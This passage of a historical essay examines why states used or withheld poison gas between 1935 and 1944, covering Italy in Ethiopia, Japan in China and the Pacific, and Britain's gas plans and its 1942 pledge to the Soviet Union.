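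Italy had some real grievances. Ethiopian soldiers had mutilated prisoners, and Carnevale accepts that there was good evidence for this. Italy also accused Ethiopia of misusing the Red Cross emblem and of firing expanding "dum-dum" bullets, which a Hague declaration of 1899 had banned. The evidence on bullets was weaker. Italy blamed Britain for supplying them, and Britain admitted exporting about a thousand in 1934 for hunting lions, but some Italian documents offered as proof turned out to be forgeries.

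Italy's orders undermine the claim that it used gas to make Ethiopia stop violating the laws of war, as the rules of reprisal required. *Force versus law* (1998), a study of the Red Cross during the war, lists in a note the reasons Mussolini gave his generals. On 27 October he allowed gas as a last resort "to overcome enemy resistance", and on 16 December for supreme reasons of defence. He first mentioned the enemy's methods of war on 28 December, after the gas attacks had begun. Italy's secrecy also weakens the claim, because a reprisal can hardly change an enemy's conduct if the enemy isn't told what it is for.

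Those rules also required Italy to try lawful remedies first, and it did not. It sent its complaint about bullets to the League on 18 December, four days before the first gas attack, which left no time for an answer. On 24 December the Ethiopian foreign minister wrote to the League that Italy might use such charges to excuse its own violations. The gas attacks were also disproportionate, because poisoning watering places and herds punished people who had not mutilated anyone. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told his French counterpart that the act of a government was very different from the atrocities of undisciplined troops.

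Lawyers also doubted whether gas could ever be a lawful reprisal for a breach that did not involve gas. A leading textbook by Lassa Oppenheim, quoted in Headway, suggested that indiscriminate gas reprisals were criminal except as retaliation in kind. Papers Past's *Reprisals Denied*, a press report of April 1936, quoted experts who held that any reprisal was illegal if it contravened agreements. That view is too broad, because it would rule out almost every reprisal. Aloisi had a better argument when he told the League Council that no convention forbade gas as a reprisal, since the Protocol does not mention reprisals. But even if he was right about the law, the facts did not support Italy's case.

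A retaliation reservation would not have helped Italy either, because Ethiopia had used no gas.

### What the League did

The League had condemned Italy as the aggressor in October and imposed sanctions in November, but these did not cover oil, and the Suez Canal stayed open to Italian ships. Haile Selassie reported the gas attacks on 30 December, and on 3 January 1936 his government asked for an impartial inquiry. On 20 January the Council left any investigation to the International Committee of the Red Cross.

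In March, after new attacks around the town of Quoram, Ethiopia appealed to all the signatories of the Protocol. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, replied that the United States was not a party and so could scarcely help. He added that Italy had never ratified the Hague Convention of 1907, which Ethiopia had also invoked, so it was not in force between the two countries. On 23 March the Committee of Thirteen, made up of the Council's members other than Italy, sent Ethiopia's complaints to Rome with a reminder of the Protocol. Eden reported this to the Commons a week later (Hansard, 1936).

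The committee first discussed the complaints themselves on 8 April. Eden wanted an inquiry into Italy's conduct alone, but Pierre-Étienne Flandin, the French foreign minister, insisted that it cover both sides, and prevailed. Britain then submitted confidential evidence of Italian gas use, and France again blocked any accusation. The Red Cross refused to share its information because it had to stay neutral. On 9 April the committee asked both governments to stop violating the laws of war, and Ethiopia protested at being treated the same as the invader.

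The committee rejected the reprisal defence. According to Hansard, Eden told the Commons on 22 April that it had informed Italy that gas could not be justified as punishment for the atrocities Italy alleged. In the same exchange he ruled out expelling Italy from the League or withdrawing the British ambassador. When a member asked whether there was enough evidence that Italy had used gas, Eden said that was a matter of opinion, though two days earlier he had told the Council that the evidence was impossible to ignore. The Spectator's *The Poison-Gas Campaign* (1936) had called the evidence decisive on 10 April.

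Badoglio entered Addis Ababa, the capital, on 5 May, before the committee on sanctions was due to meet around 11 May. The League lifted its sanctions in July. Italy went on using gas against Ethiopian resistance fighters until 1939 and did not officially admit to any use of gas in Ethiopia until 1996.

Carnevale and Mattioli both attribute the League's weakness to Britain and France wanting to keep Mussolini as an ally against Germany. The Protocol did not oblige either country to help Ethiopia.

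### Gas and the Italian victory

Haile Selassie blamed Ethiopia's defeat largely on gas. Grip and Hart argue that it helped turn the fighting in Italy's favour, disrupted communications and demoralised troops. Carnevale considers it a weapon of terror that did not decide the war, and Mattioli thinks Italy would have won without it.

This judgement depends partly on the balance of forces, on which the sources differ widely. Grip and Hart give 110,000 Italian soldiers against some 800,000 Ethiopians. Mattioli estimates that Italy deployed about 520,000 men, including 100,000 military labourers, against perhaps 250,000 Ethiopians. If Mattioli is closer to the truth, Italy had more men as well as tanks and almost complete control of the air, and gas looks like a way to speed up a likely victory. Speed mattered because of the rains. In January the British Foreign Office doubted that Italy could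 win before they began unless the emperor died or Italy used gas on a massive scale.

Gas probably mattered most in December, when it helped halt an Ethiopian offensive that had embarrassed the Italian command. It is less clear whether Italy used gas at the end of the war. Grip and Hart place gas attacks in the final battles around Lake Ashangi in April, and Ethiopia listed attacks on Quoram on 4–7 April. Carnevale maintains that the Italians did not use gas in the final pursuit because their own troops were too close to the retreating enemy.

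### What restrained Italy, and what did not

Italy's breach freed Ethiopia to reply with gas, but Ethiopia had none. Mattioli lists Ethiopia's inability to retaliate among five conditions that made the attacks easier, along with the will to wage unlimited war, the indifference of the League and the Western powers, the distance between bomber crews and their victims, and racism. One war is not enough to show how much each condition mattered. But it does show that a promise not to use gas gives a state little protection if that state cannot retaliate and no other government will enforce the promise.

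Mussolini sometimes held back because he worried about how other governments would react. An oil embargo or the closing of the Suez Canal could have crippled his campaign. He spared Addis Ababa from bombing because foreigners lived there. In early January his deputy foreign minister, Fulvio Suvich, warned him of the political repercussions of gas, and Mussolini asked Badoglio to avoid further attacks. Mattioli finds that the bombing stopped for a few days whenever foreign protests grew loud and resumed when they died down.

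Italy did not use germ weapons either. Carnevale reports that Mussolini authorised them in February, but Badoglio refused because he could not predict their effects. Mattioli writes that Mussolini himself recognised the political damage they would cause and the danger to his own troops. Neither account includes fear of Ethiopian retaliation as a reason.

### Conclusions in London, Paris and Berlin

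British leaders saw the episode as a warning for their own cities. Eden told ministers on 30 March that they had to prevent the totalitarian states from using gas in a future European war. On 18 April Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin asked what guarantee Europe had if a great European nation could sign the Protocol and still use gas in Africa. Malta, Gibraltar and Aden had already been asking London for gas masks before the invasion began. Alfred Duff Cooper, the war secretary, told the Commons on 7 April that the army did not train in using gas as a weapon, though according to Hansard he also acknowledged that it studied methods of use as part of its training in defence.

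The French documents that Carnevale cites concern diplomacy and show ministers more worried about losing Italy than about gas. Mattioli quotes Colonel Rudolf von Xylander, a lecturer at the German war academy, whose 1937 book on the military lessons of the campaign described the campaign as the first modern war of annihilation on colonial soil. This was one officer's view of the war as a whole, so it is weak evidence of what German planners thought about gas.

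In February 1937 a member of the Commons proposed that the powers promise never to use gas on towns and agree to jointly punish any state that did. Lord Cranborne, under-secretary for foreign affairs, answered that, on gas, all the principal nations had already signed the Protocol, according to Hansard's *Poison gas and bombing towns*.

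## Japan's use of gas in China and restraint towards the United States, 1937–1945

Japanese forces used chemical weapons in China on as many as 2,091 occasions between 1937 and 1945, but only a few times against American or British troops. Grunden (2017) argues in *No Retaliation in Kind* that the main reason was whether the enemy could retaliate with gas. China could not, while the United States could have made far more gas than Japan. Because the same army used gas far more against one enemy than the other in the same years, this is the closest the war comes to a controlled comparison. The comparison is still rough, because Chinese and American troops also differed in equipment and fought Japan on different ground.

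The Protocol cannot explain why Japan used gas in China but not against the United States, because Japan had signed but not ratified it and so had no obligations under it to either country. The 1899 Hague declaration on gas shells cannot explain this either, because the United States had never joined it.

### Production and agents

The Japanese army made most of its gas on Ōkunoshima, a small island near Hiroshima, where production began in 1929. According to Doglia (2018), in *Ōkunoshima and Japan's Chemical Arsenal*, the island produced 6,616 tons between 1931 and 1945. Yearly production of mustard gas rose from 15 tons in 1936 to 1,138 in 1941. The army filled more than two million shells and other munitions with lethal agents, and nearly five million grenades with non-lethal ones. Doglia estimates that Britain produced five times as much gas as Japan, Germany ten times and the United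 States twenty times.

Estimates of Japan's maximum capacity to produce toxic agents differ widely. Doglia puts it at 2,700 tons a month across 27 facilities. Grunden's figures for Ōkunoshima at its peak add up to about 380 tons a month, and American investigators found only one army plant and one navy plant making toxic agents. The lower figure fits the island's recorded output much better.

The army named its agents by colour for secrecy. "Yellow" meant the blister agents mustard gas and lewisite, an arsenic compound that acts faster than mustard. "Green" was tear gas, and "red" was diphenylcyanoarsine, a sneezing and vomiting agent that soldiers usually released as smoke from candles. Japanese officers called red and green "special smoke" and insisted that they were not poison gas.

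### The orders to use gas

According to Doglia, the Japanese garrison in colonial Taiwan bombed rebels with mustard gas, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide in 1930 without Tokyo's approval. When war with China began in 1937, the army ministry forbade lethal gas because it feared the international reaction.

Many Japanese field commanders were reluctant to use gas at first. Wakabayashi, in *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, reports that they found it demeaning and worried that troops would come to depend on it. The army used early attacks partly as tests for an expected war with the Soviet Union. By the spring of 1938, Chinese resistance had overcome the commanders' reluctance, and gas became a routine weapon.

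In 1938 General Hata Shunroku, who commanded the army in central China, obtained approval from Imperial General Headquarters to use tear and sneezing gas, and his forces used both in the Xuzhou and Wuhan campaigns. Headquarters went further on 13 May 1939, when it issued Directive 452 ordering field units to "employ special material yellow" and study its value in occupied territory. According to *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a post on the history blog Far Outliers, Emperor Hirohito approved a request in July 1940 from Prince Kan'in, the army chief of staff, to let the commander in southern China use poison gas.

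American investigators did not know all this when they questioned Japan's generals after the war. The Office of the Chief Chemical Officer at the American headquarters in Tokyo (GHQ, AFPAC) published their findings in its *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946). The report concluded that the army chief of staff had authorised gas in China, probably without asking the emperor. Directive 452 makes the last point doubtful, since Japanese historians generally agree that the emperor normally knew of and approved such directives.

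All the officers questioned denied using mustard gas or lewisite. Tojo Hideki, prime minister from 1941 to 1944 and war minister from 1940, said he had allowed only "harassing agents" of the kind police used everywhere. Hata said his troops could use sneezing gas at any time. Directive 452 contradicts the denials. The claim that the smoke was harmless is contradicted by the army's training booklet of April 1939, which describes Chinese soldiers who suffocated after pressing their noses and mouths into the ground to escape it.

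### Documented attacks and their reliability

Some of the best evidence of Japan's gas use in China is in a US War Department file of November 1941, which Wakabayashi transcribed. After fighting at Matang on the Yangtze in July 1938, a British doctor named Talbot examined 19 Chinese soldiers. Four others had died the day before. Six of the 19 were very seriously ill, with damaged eyes and pneumonia, and he expected five of them to die. Talbot diagnosed mustard gas. An officer of the US Chemical Warfare Service who read his report agreed that the Japanese had used gas, but thought the blindness and paralysis pointed to crude lewisite. He suspected that the Japanese had been running a small field test on Chinese troops.

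China's own claims were less careful. The government sent the League of Nations captured Japanese orders for an attack near Anqing in June 1938, which allotted hundreds of gas canisters. In its notes, it identified "green gas" as chlorine. Joseph Stilwell, then the American military attaché, doubted that the Japanese had used chlorine, and he was probably right, because green was the code for tear gas.

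In October 1941 Chinese troops broke through the defences of Yichang, a Japanese-held city on the Yangtze, and the Japanese fired gas at them. The American attaché in China at first called the reports vague and unreliable. Military intelligence in Washington accepted them after the American journalist Jack Belden visited the front and talked to doctors and soldiers. A Chinese spokesman reported 340 gas shells and about 1,350 gas casualties, of whom 750 died. A later message gave 300 bombs and more than 1,000 shells, which the Chemical Warfare Service thought a better match for so many casualties. Grunden, using another American summary, gives 1,600 casualties and 600 deaths. The historians Awaya Kentarō and Yoshimi Yoshiaki later found Japanese army documents that support the Chinese account, and they concluded that only gas saved the Japanese from defeat there.

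Totals for the whole war are much less certain. China had announced 876 gas attacks by November 1941, a figure that American intelligence said it could not check. The following June a Chinese spokesman spoke of 800, according to the Evening Post's *Critical Time Ahead* (1942). Later counts range from 886 to 2,091 attacks, and casualty estimates from 36,968 to 80,000. Grunden warns that these numbers are still hard to document. Many attacks used only tear gas or sneezing smoke, which leave little trace. Dividing the highest casualty estimate by the highest number of attacks gives about 38 casualties per attack, so Yichang was far from typical.

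### The Chinese appeal and Roosevelt's warning

China complained to the League of Nations in May 1938 about Japan's use of gas. The League Council condemned it that month and in September called for an investigation, but Japan went on using gas. Doglia suggests that the League's weak response to Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia may have encouraged Japan to use lethal agents.

In the spring of 1942, China asked the United States to threaten Japan publicly, as Winston Churchill had recently threatened Germany on behalf of the Soviet Union. The Chinese foreign minister, T. V. Soong, brought the State Department a telegram reporting that the Japanese had just used gas shells and bombs in Zhejiang province. Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, who recorded the request in *Memorandum of Conversation*, replied that only the president could decide.

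On 5 June 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt warned that if Japan persisted in using gas against China or any other Allied country, his government would treat it as an attack on the United States, and that "retaliation in kind and in full measure will be meted out" (Roosevelt, 1942, *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*). He was promising to use American gas on behalf of a country that had none, roughly the protection that Ethiopia had lacked.

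Japan's use of gas in China did not fall afterwards. Grunden finds that attacks with vomiting and blister agents increased in 1942 and 1943, though some of the increase may reflect better reporting once the United States was in the war. Tojo and Hata said that the policy of using tear and sneezing gas lasted until at least late 1944, and Chinese sources list alleged attacks up to May 1945. Grunden thinks that Roosevelt's warnings, repeated in 1943, may eventually have reduced gas use in China. If they did, the effect took more than a year to appear, and by then Japan was closing its gas plants anyway.

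The American threat to retaliate was not very credible. The United States did not have enough gas in the Pacific in 1942 to retaliate on a large scale, and its government had shown little urgency about gas in China before then. Roosevelt had denounced Japan's gas attacks in 1938, but Wakabayashi finds a "remarkable lack of American concern" in the 1941 file, which went to the president and others. In July 1942, a month after the warning, the Chinese ambassador in London gave the Allied governments on the Pacific War Council a detailed paper on Japanese gas, and they ignored it. The lack of response to each attack would have made further attacks look safer to Japan.

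### Orders to withhold gas from American forces

Japan's restraint towards the Western powers began before it was at war with them. In July 1941, as Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the army chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, issued a directive prohibiting gas there. Far Outliers infers that the reason was fear that Western countries could reply in kind. When Japan attacked the United States and the British Empire that December, the army again ordered its commanders not to use gas. According to Grunden, commanders in the Pacific could use it only in defence and only if the Allies had used it first.

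Japanese soldiers broke this restraint a few times. Doglia records that they used tear gas against British troops in February 1942, and they used toxic smoke against Americans on Guadalcanal on 23 and 28 January 1943. Grunden thinks a few desperate men were responsible. Japan's restraint applied only to the battlefield. According to the Associated Press' *Report Alleges Chemical Arms Atrocities by Japan in WWII*, Yuki Tanaka argued in 1988 that Japan had tested poison on prisoners of war, including Americans.

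The high command took the risk of unauthorised use seriously. The army's chemical warfare school stopped teaching offensive gas tactics in 1942, and its officers said this was because the emperor feared that troops would use gas without orders. Several gas units lost their role or disbanded at about the same time.

In February 1944 Japan promised the United States, through the pope's representative in Washington, that it would not use gas if the Americans did not. The U.S. State Department's *Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas* dates the message to 15 February and the American answer to 30 March.

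Japan's restraint was tested most in the summer of 1944, when American forces landed in the Mariana Islands. Tojo told his interrogators that the General Staff wanted to use gas there and that he forbade it. He could do so because from February to July 1944 he was chief of the General Staff as well as war minister. Sugiyama, who succeeded him as war minister, kept the same policy.

On 15 July, according to Doglia, the General Staff prohibited all chemical shells and withdrew stocks from the front. The Office of the Chief Chemical Officer attributes this to Japanese commanders' fear that Germany would turn to gas in desperation and that the Allies would then retaliate against Japan as well. The commanders also wanted to keep gas away from isolated units that might use it in a hopeless position and give the Americans a reason to retaliate on a large scale. They were even prepared to overlook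 small local gas attacks by the Allies. Production of toxic agents ended at about the same time as the ban.

### Evidence for each motive

Most of the evidence about motives comes from interrogations in 1945 and 1946. The men questioned feared trial as war criminals, though the Tokyo tribunal later dropped the gas charges. On 15 August 1945 the government had ordered its records destroyed. Fear of America was a safe motive to admit, and it may have pleased the interrogators, who came from the Chemical Warfare Service and believed in the value of chemical weapons. But the orders of 1941, the end of production and the withdrawal of munitions show the same caution, and they do not depend on what the generals later said.

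Fear of American retaliation is the best-supported explanation for Japan's restraint towards the United States. Most of those questioned said that using gas against the Western powers would have required the emperor's personal decision, because those powers could retaliate against the homeland. In China, the army could use gas on its own authority. Tojo said Roosevelt's warning had strengthened a view he already held, and Major General Akiyama, a former head of the chemical warfare school, said it had probably prevented gas attacks from spreading across the Pacific. The warning may therefore have reinforced Japan's restraint towards the Americans, but done little to protect the Chinese, as it was meant to do.

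Japan feared retaliation partly because its cities were vulnerable. Tojo described Japan as an island country with densely populated areas that were open to attack from the air. The government distributed nearly ten million gas masks to civilians from 1941, but many were of poor quality, and the country had only four public gas shelters. The army's research institute suggested that people without masks breathe through bamboo tubes packed with cloth and coal and protect their eyes with swimming goggles. The army considered using gas against landings on the home islands but rejected the idea, partly because American fire raids had shown how exposed the cities were.

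A shortage of munitions only partly explains Japan's restraint. By the time an invasion was close, Japan had too little gas for large operations, and it needed its remaining aircraft for suicide attacks with explosives. But an army that had filled two million lethal shells could have used gas on a few Pacific islands. The shortage mattered mainly because Japan would have lost any exchange of gas attacks that followed. Tojo made this point when he said that Japanese output could never match America's.

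Legal and moral scruples about gas existed in the Japanese army, but they were weak. Doglia writes that in the 1920s an army minister, Tanaka Giichi, rejected a plan for a gas offensive on humanitarian grounds. Tojo listed Japan's treaty obligations first among his reasons for not using gas against the Americans, yet he had approved sneezing gas in China despite them. If a norm against gas had caused this restraint, it should have protected Chinese soldiers too.

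Gas was also less useful against Americans. Hata recalled that Chinese soldiers, most of whom had no masks, would "break and run" from sneezing gas, while American troops had masks and training. Grunden adds that the Japanese preferred to use gas when attacking in open country, whereas in the Pacific they were mostly defending islands at close quarters. These differences probably reduced the temptation to use gas but did not remove it. Under Japanese doctrine, gas was valuable in defence, and the General Staff would hardly have asked for it in the Marianas if it had thought gas useless there.

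Race is harder to rule out as an explanation. Doglia describes Tojo as opposing lethal gas against "non-Asian opponents", and Mattioli counted racism among the conditions that made Italy's attacks in Ethiopia easier. The Western powers and the Soviet Union could retaliate with gas and China could not, so comparing Japan's treatment of them cannot fully separate racism from fear of retaliation. Japan's readiness to overlook small Allied gas attacks does favour fear of retaliation, because contempt for the Chinese would not explain it.

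## Britain's plans for gas and its pledge to the Soviet Union, 1940–1944

Unlike Japan, Britain had a duty under the Protocol to at least some of its enemies, because it had ratified in 1930 and reserved only the right to retaliate. Yet in June 1940 the head of the British army proposed using gas on German troops, who had not used it, and in July 1944 Prime Minister Winston Churchill asked for a study of gas attacks on German cities. Between those dates Churchill promised to use gas against Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. British officials recorded their reasons at the time, so this evidence is less affected by hindsight than what Japanese generals told American interrogators.

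### Gas on the invasion beaches, 1940

At a meeting in April 1940, army and air staff officers recorded that government policy allowed gas only in retaliation. They added that "there might be a change of heart" once the war became really grim, according to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, which drew on once-secret files in the Public Record Office. By June the army had escaped from Dunkirk without much of its equipment, and a German invasion looked likely.

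On 15 June General Sir John Dill, Chief of the Imperial General Staff and the army's professional head, circulated a memorandum, *The Use of Gas in Home Defence*. He wanted aircraft to spray gas on German troops as they landed, whether or not the Germans had used it first. He wrote that men crowded on a beach in the confusion of landing would make "a splendid target" and that spray would probably affect more of them than high explosive. Aircraft could also deliver gas quickly, which mattered because an invasion might come with little warning. A landing alone would not have released Britain from the Protocol, because Britain's reservation took effect only when an enemy used gas. Dill justified the proposal by writing that the nation's existence was at stake and that the enemy recognised no rules "save those of expediency", and he offered no legal argument.

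Dill's colleagues objected. The Director of Home Defence replied that Britain would throw away "the incalculable moral advantage of keeping our pledges" for a minor tactical surprise, and that German retaliation would be very serious "in this overcrowded little island". Major General Henderson, whom The Herald describes as Dill's chief of staff, wrote that if Britain started gas warfare, "some of us would begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won".

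The warning about an overcrowded island is plainly about deterrence. The point about pledges is harder to classify because the director valued Britain's good name partly as an asset in the war. Only Henderson's objection would have been just as strong if Germany had had no gas. Although it is one officer's remark, it is good evidence that some senior soldiers valued the norm for its own sake, even when breaking it might have helped to save the country.

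Churchill sided with Dill. On 30 June he asked General Hastings Ismay, his representative on the Chiefs of Staff committee, how much gas Britain was making each month and said production should speed up. He thought there were no better targets for mustard gas than beaches the Germans had seized, and saw "no need to wait for the enemy to adopt such methods". He predicted that the Germans would use gas if they thought it would benefit them. According to Aspects of History's *Churchill and Mustard Gas*, a draft directive of 24 June told the air force commander in Northern Ireland to use gas on German invaders and on any members of the Irish Republican Army who supported them. By May 1941 the plans covered neutral Eire too.

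By the autumn the official position had moved back to retaliation. The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (8 October 1940) quotes a minute Churchill wrote on 28 September, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". This seems to reverse what he had written in June, but the September minute was about German civilians, so he may not have meant it to cover invasion beaches. General Alan Brooke, who commanded the home forces from July 1940, later wrote in a note added to his diary that he "had every intention of using sprayed mustard gas on the beaches". The note does not make clear whether he would have waited for the Germans to use gas first.

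The Air Staff spelled out the military disadvantage of waiting for Germany to use gas first. Crews could load gas bombs onto ordinary racks at once, but they needed about 12 hours to fit spray tanks. If they fitted the tanks only after a German gas attack, they would miss the first hours of the landing, when Dill expected the best targets. A government that intended to keep its promise therefore had to accept a slower reply or fit the tanks in advance, which would also have let squadrons use gas first at a moment's notice.

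### What Britain could have used, and when

*Distribution of Gas Weapons in the United Kingdom*, an appendix to the Air Staff's paper, lists the spray tanks that the air force had stocked for use against an invasion. Lysanders, light aircraft that worked with the army, had 316 tanks of 250 pounds, including 66 about to arrive at their stations. Battle and Blenheim bombers had 830 tanks of 500 pounds, and Wellingtons had 76 of 1,000 pounds. Each aircraft carried two tanks, so there were enough for about 610 sorties. The tanks' total nominal weight was only about 250 tons, so they held at most that much gas, less than Italy dropped on Ethiopia in its entire campaign. That amount could still have done terrible harm if sprayed on a few beaches within a day or two. On 8 October the Air Ministry (1940) judged spraying capacity "still limited", with one Wellington squadron fully equipped and a second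 in training, but it was satisfied with the supply of gas bombs.

The army was less ready. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Chemical Warfare* (1941), a report of 18 February on preparations for retaliation, listed about 50,000 filled shells for the army's standard field gun but only 23,000 fuzes for them. The army had released 20,000 shells to the Middle East. Twelve chemical warfare companies relied on the Livens projector, which was designed for static warfare and had a range of about a mile. The navy had no gas shells and saw little need for them.

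| Date | British holdings | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the war, 1939 | About 500 tons of mustard gas | Aspects of History |
| 8 October 1940 | Spray tanks for about 610 sorties; enough gas bombs, with planned production, to make up a quarter of the night bomb load indefinitely | Air Ministry and its appendix |
| 18 February 1941 | About 50,000 filled field-gun shells; enough gas bombs and spray for four to five days if bombers carried nothing else | Chiefs of Staff Committee |
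| 31 October 1941 | 12,771 tons of gas, against a target of 18,546 | Minute to Churchill, 20 November 1941 |
| 1944 | More than 700,000 gas bombs and spray tanks; almost 4.5 million army shells and mines | The Herald |
| End of the war, 1945 | About 41,000 tons of mustard gas | Aspects of History |

The bomb estimates of October 1940 and February 1941 look inconsistent. The later one assumed that every bomber would fly twice a day, far more often than in the night operations of the previous autumn. At that rate, the stock would have run out in two to three weeks if gas made up a quarter of the bombing.

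Churchill thought the build-up far too slow. He demanded to know who had neglected his orders, adding that "those concerned should be beaten up" (Von Hippel, 2022). In his minute of 20 November, the cover note to *Chemical Warfare* (1941), the minister responsible for supply told Churchill that he had authorised new plants to make 1,500 tons of mustard gas and 1,000 tons of phosgene a month, starting in 1942 and reaching full output in 1943.

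Some historians give lack of preparation as a main reason why the great powers did not use gas. Schmidt (2017), in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, disputes this for the Allies, arguing that no shortage would have held them back "if the military situation had required it". In the summer of 1940, Dill and Churchill wanted to use gas even though Britain had very little of it, which supports Schmidt's argument about intentions. The Germans never landed, however, so this does not show what Britain would have done.

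### Stalin's request and the broadcast of 10 May 1942

In March 1942 the Soviet ambassador, Ivan Maisky, told Churchill of signs that Germany might use gas in its spring offensive. Churchill consulted his colleagues and the Chiefs of Staff and then wrote to Joseph Stalin. A Soviet edition of the wartime messages, Stalin's *Correspondence with Winston S. Churchill and Clement R. Attlee*, includes their exchange. In the message Stalin received on 21 March, Churchill promised that Britain would treat gas used against Russia "exactly as if it was directed against ourselves". He said he had been building up an immense store of gas bombs and would use them on "all suitable objectives in Western Germany". He also asked whether a public warning might deter the Germans, adding that he first needed time to bring Britain's gas defences to extreme readiness.

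Stalin replied on 29 March. He wanted the public warning by the end of April or early May, and offered to issue a similar one against gas attacks on Britain. He also asked Churchill to extend the pledge to gas attacks by Finland, which was fighting beside Germany, and to threaten Germany in that case too. He requested chemical supplies for defence and for retaliation. The two governments were coordinating a policy on gas that the Protocol had left to each state.

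Churchill agreed to a warning in early May and promised to mention Finland, "though I do not see how we can get at them", but he left it out. Churchill (1942), in *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Broadcast Report on the War*, told the British public on 10 May that the Soviet government feared a German gas attack. He repeated that Britain would not use "this odious weapon" unless the Germans did so first. If Hitler used it on Russia without provocation, he said, Britain would use its growing air strength to attack "military objectives in Germany" with as much gas as it could deliver.

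The limit to military objectives would have protected German civilians less than it appeared to. In 1940 the Air Staff had planned to answer gas attacks on British civilians by bombing the targets on its existing list that would affect German civilians most immediately. It thought the Ruhr was probably the best area to attack and that gas should make up about a quarter of the bomb load. The factories and ports that Churchill called military objectives were in cities that the air force was already bombing, including Lübeck and Rostock.

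Phillips (2022), in *Eighty years ago the British risk compromising Ultra intelligence*, traces the broadcast to an ambiguous German message, deciphered by British codebreakers, that seemed to point to preparations for a gas attack. The message may have influenced the timing, but it cannot explain the decision to issue a warning, because Churchill had raised the idea in March and on 10 April had promised Stalin that he would give one.

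Germany responded with its own threat, which the Wairarapa Times-Age reported in *Bluster in Berlin* (1942). A German news agency warned that if Churchill dared to order gas attacks, it would soon become clear who would suffer terrible consequences. The Otago Daily Times, another New Zealand newspaper, reported that German radio, after 24 hours' silence, also said Germany would keep its 1939 pledge not to use gas first. Within days, both governments had publicly repeated that they would not use gas first, and each had claimed that the other was likely to.

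### A threat made for an ally

A threat made on behalf of another country, which strategists call *extended deterrence*, is harder to make believable than a threat in self-defence. Britain would have had little left to lose by retaliating if German aircraft had dropped gas on London, but keeping its pledge after a gas attack on Soviet troops alone would have meant starting a gas war over its own cities. Churchill recognised this risk, telling Stalin that the pledge might "draw upon our citizens this new form of attack".

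Some government actions made the threat more convincing. Civilian gas defences were the first item on the War Cabinet's agenda on 31 March 1942, according to The National Archives' catalogue (1942). British planners also studied how heavily the Axis could attack Britain, the Middle East, India and Burma if gas warfare began that May, according to a document in History Commons. In his broadcast, Churchill told people to check their precautions, and speaking publicly made it embarrassing for him to back down. *The Spectator's Poison Gas (1942)* said he had the nation's fullest backing. Two days after the broadcast, John Tinker wrote to Churchill to recommend answering gas with explosives instead, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's catalogue (1942).

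Britain's reservation to the Protocol made the threat lawful, since it applied even when Britain was not the victim. Under Stalin's request about Finland, Britain would have gassed Germany in response to a Finnish gas attack, which would have been lawful only if Finland counted as Germany's ally. Finland and Germany had no treaty of alliance, and the British reservation mentioned only allies, while the Soviet one covered allies "in fact". By leaving Finland out, Churchill also avoided this legal question, though neither leader is on record as having raised it.

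To carry out its pledge, Britain would depend on the Soviet government for reports of gas attacks on the Russian front, and that government had strong reason to want more British pressure on Germany. Within five days of the broadcast, *The New Zealand Herald's Gas in Warfare (1942)* discussed reports that Germany had used gas in the Crimea. Britain did not retaliate. In May 1943 two members of the Commons asked Churchill to have neutral observers confirm any German use before Britain acted, and one of them, Richard Stokes, recalled how often false gas reports had circulated in the First World War. According to Hansard (1943), Churchill refused to involve neutrals. He said the government would have to be convinced, but that he had "very good confidence" in information from the Russians. Whether Britain began using gas would therefore depend on the judgement of a few ministers and on Stalin's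 honesty.

Churchill renewed the threat in April 1943, after a rumour from Spain that the Germans were planning to use gas on the Soviet front. He offered Stalin a fresh warning in a telegram listed by the Churchill Archives Centre (1943), and Stalin's reply, in the same archive, supported it. Downing Street issued a statement on 21 April, as the Press Association's *Poison Gas* reported. Churchill was in a stronger position than Roosevelt had been when he made the same kind of promise to China in June 1942, because Britain had large stocks and bombers within reach of Germany, and Germany had mostly or entirely refrained from using gas.

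### Soviet stocks and defences

The Soviet Union had its own gas, so its safety did not depend wholly on the British promise. By the 1930s its programme no longer lagged behind those of other industrial powers, according to NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview*. *Chemical Weapons in Russia* (1994), by the chemist Lev Fedorov, gives the fullest account of production and puts the pre-war capacity for mustard gas at 2,250 tonnes a year at one Moscow plant and 6,000 at the Chapayevsk plant.

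Actual output was much lower. Chapayevsk made only 591.5 tonnes in 1934 and ran intermittently until the war. It then produced lewisite and phosgene until 1945 and mustard gas until 1943, when the managers stopped because they could not prevent injuries to workers. Workers filled munitions from open vessels and topped them up with cans and teakettles, and in the first half of 1942 the plant recorded 280 disabling accidents. Stalingrad, Dzerzhinsk and Berezniki also made mustard gas. Fedorov gives no total for the Soviet stockpile in 1942, and without one it is hard to say how heavily the Red Army could have retaliated.

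Stalin's correspondence suggests that the Soviet Union needed protection against gas more urgently than it needed more mustard gas. Churchill offered at least 1,000 tons of mustard gas and 1,000 tons of bleach by the first available ship. Stalin thanked him on 22 April but said other chemicals were more pressing. He asked instead for 1,000 tons of calcium hypochlorite and 1,000 tons of chloramine, which destroy mustard gas on skin and equipment, or failing these, 2,000 tons of what the Soviet edition calls "liquid Bleaching". The Churchill Archives Centre catalogue identifies this as liquid chlorine. Chlorine is also a raw material for phosgene, so the list was not purely defensive. Still, since Stalin turned down the free mustard gas, the Soviet Union probably had enough for its immediate needs or could not safely use more until its troops were better protected.

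An informant quoted in the CIA intelligence report *Chemical Warfare Training, Organization, and Activity in the Soviet Army*, released in 2011, said Soviet soldiers learned that their army would use gas only in retaliation, but advised against relying on this too much.

### Churchill's minute of July 1944

On 6 July 1944, a month after the Normandy landings, Churchill sent Ismay a four-page minute on gas, nearly all of which *The Herald* has since printed. German flying bombs were falling on London, and Churchill expected long-range rockets to follow. Jones and Lewis (1987) explain in *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* that the rockets alarmed him so much because British intelligence estimated the warhead at three to seven tons, when it was one, and feared up to 4,000 casualties from each rocket. R. V. Jones had been the Air Ministry's head of scientific intelligence.

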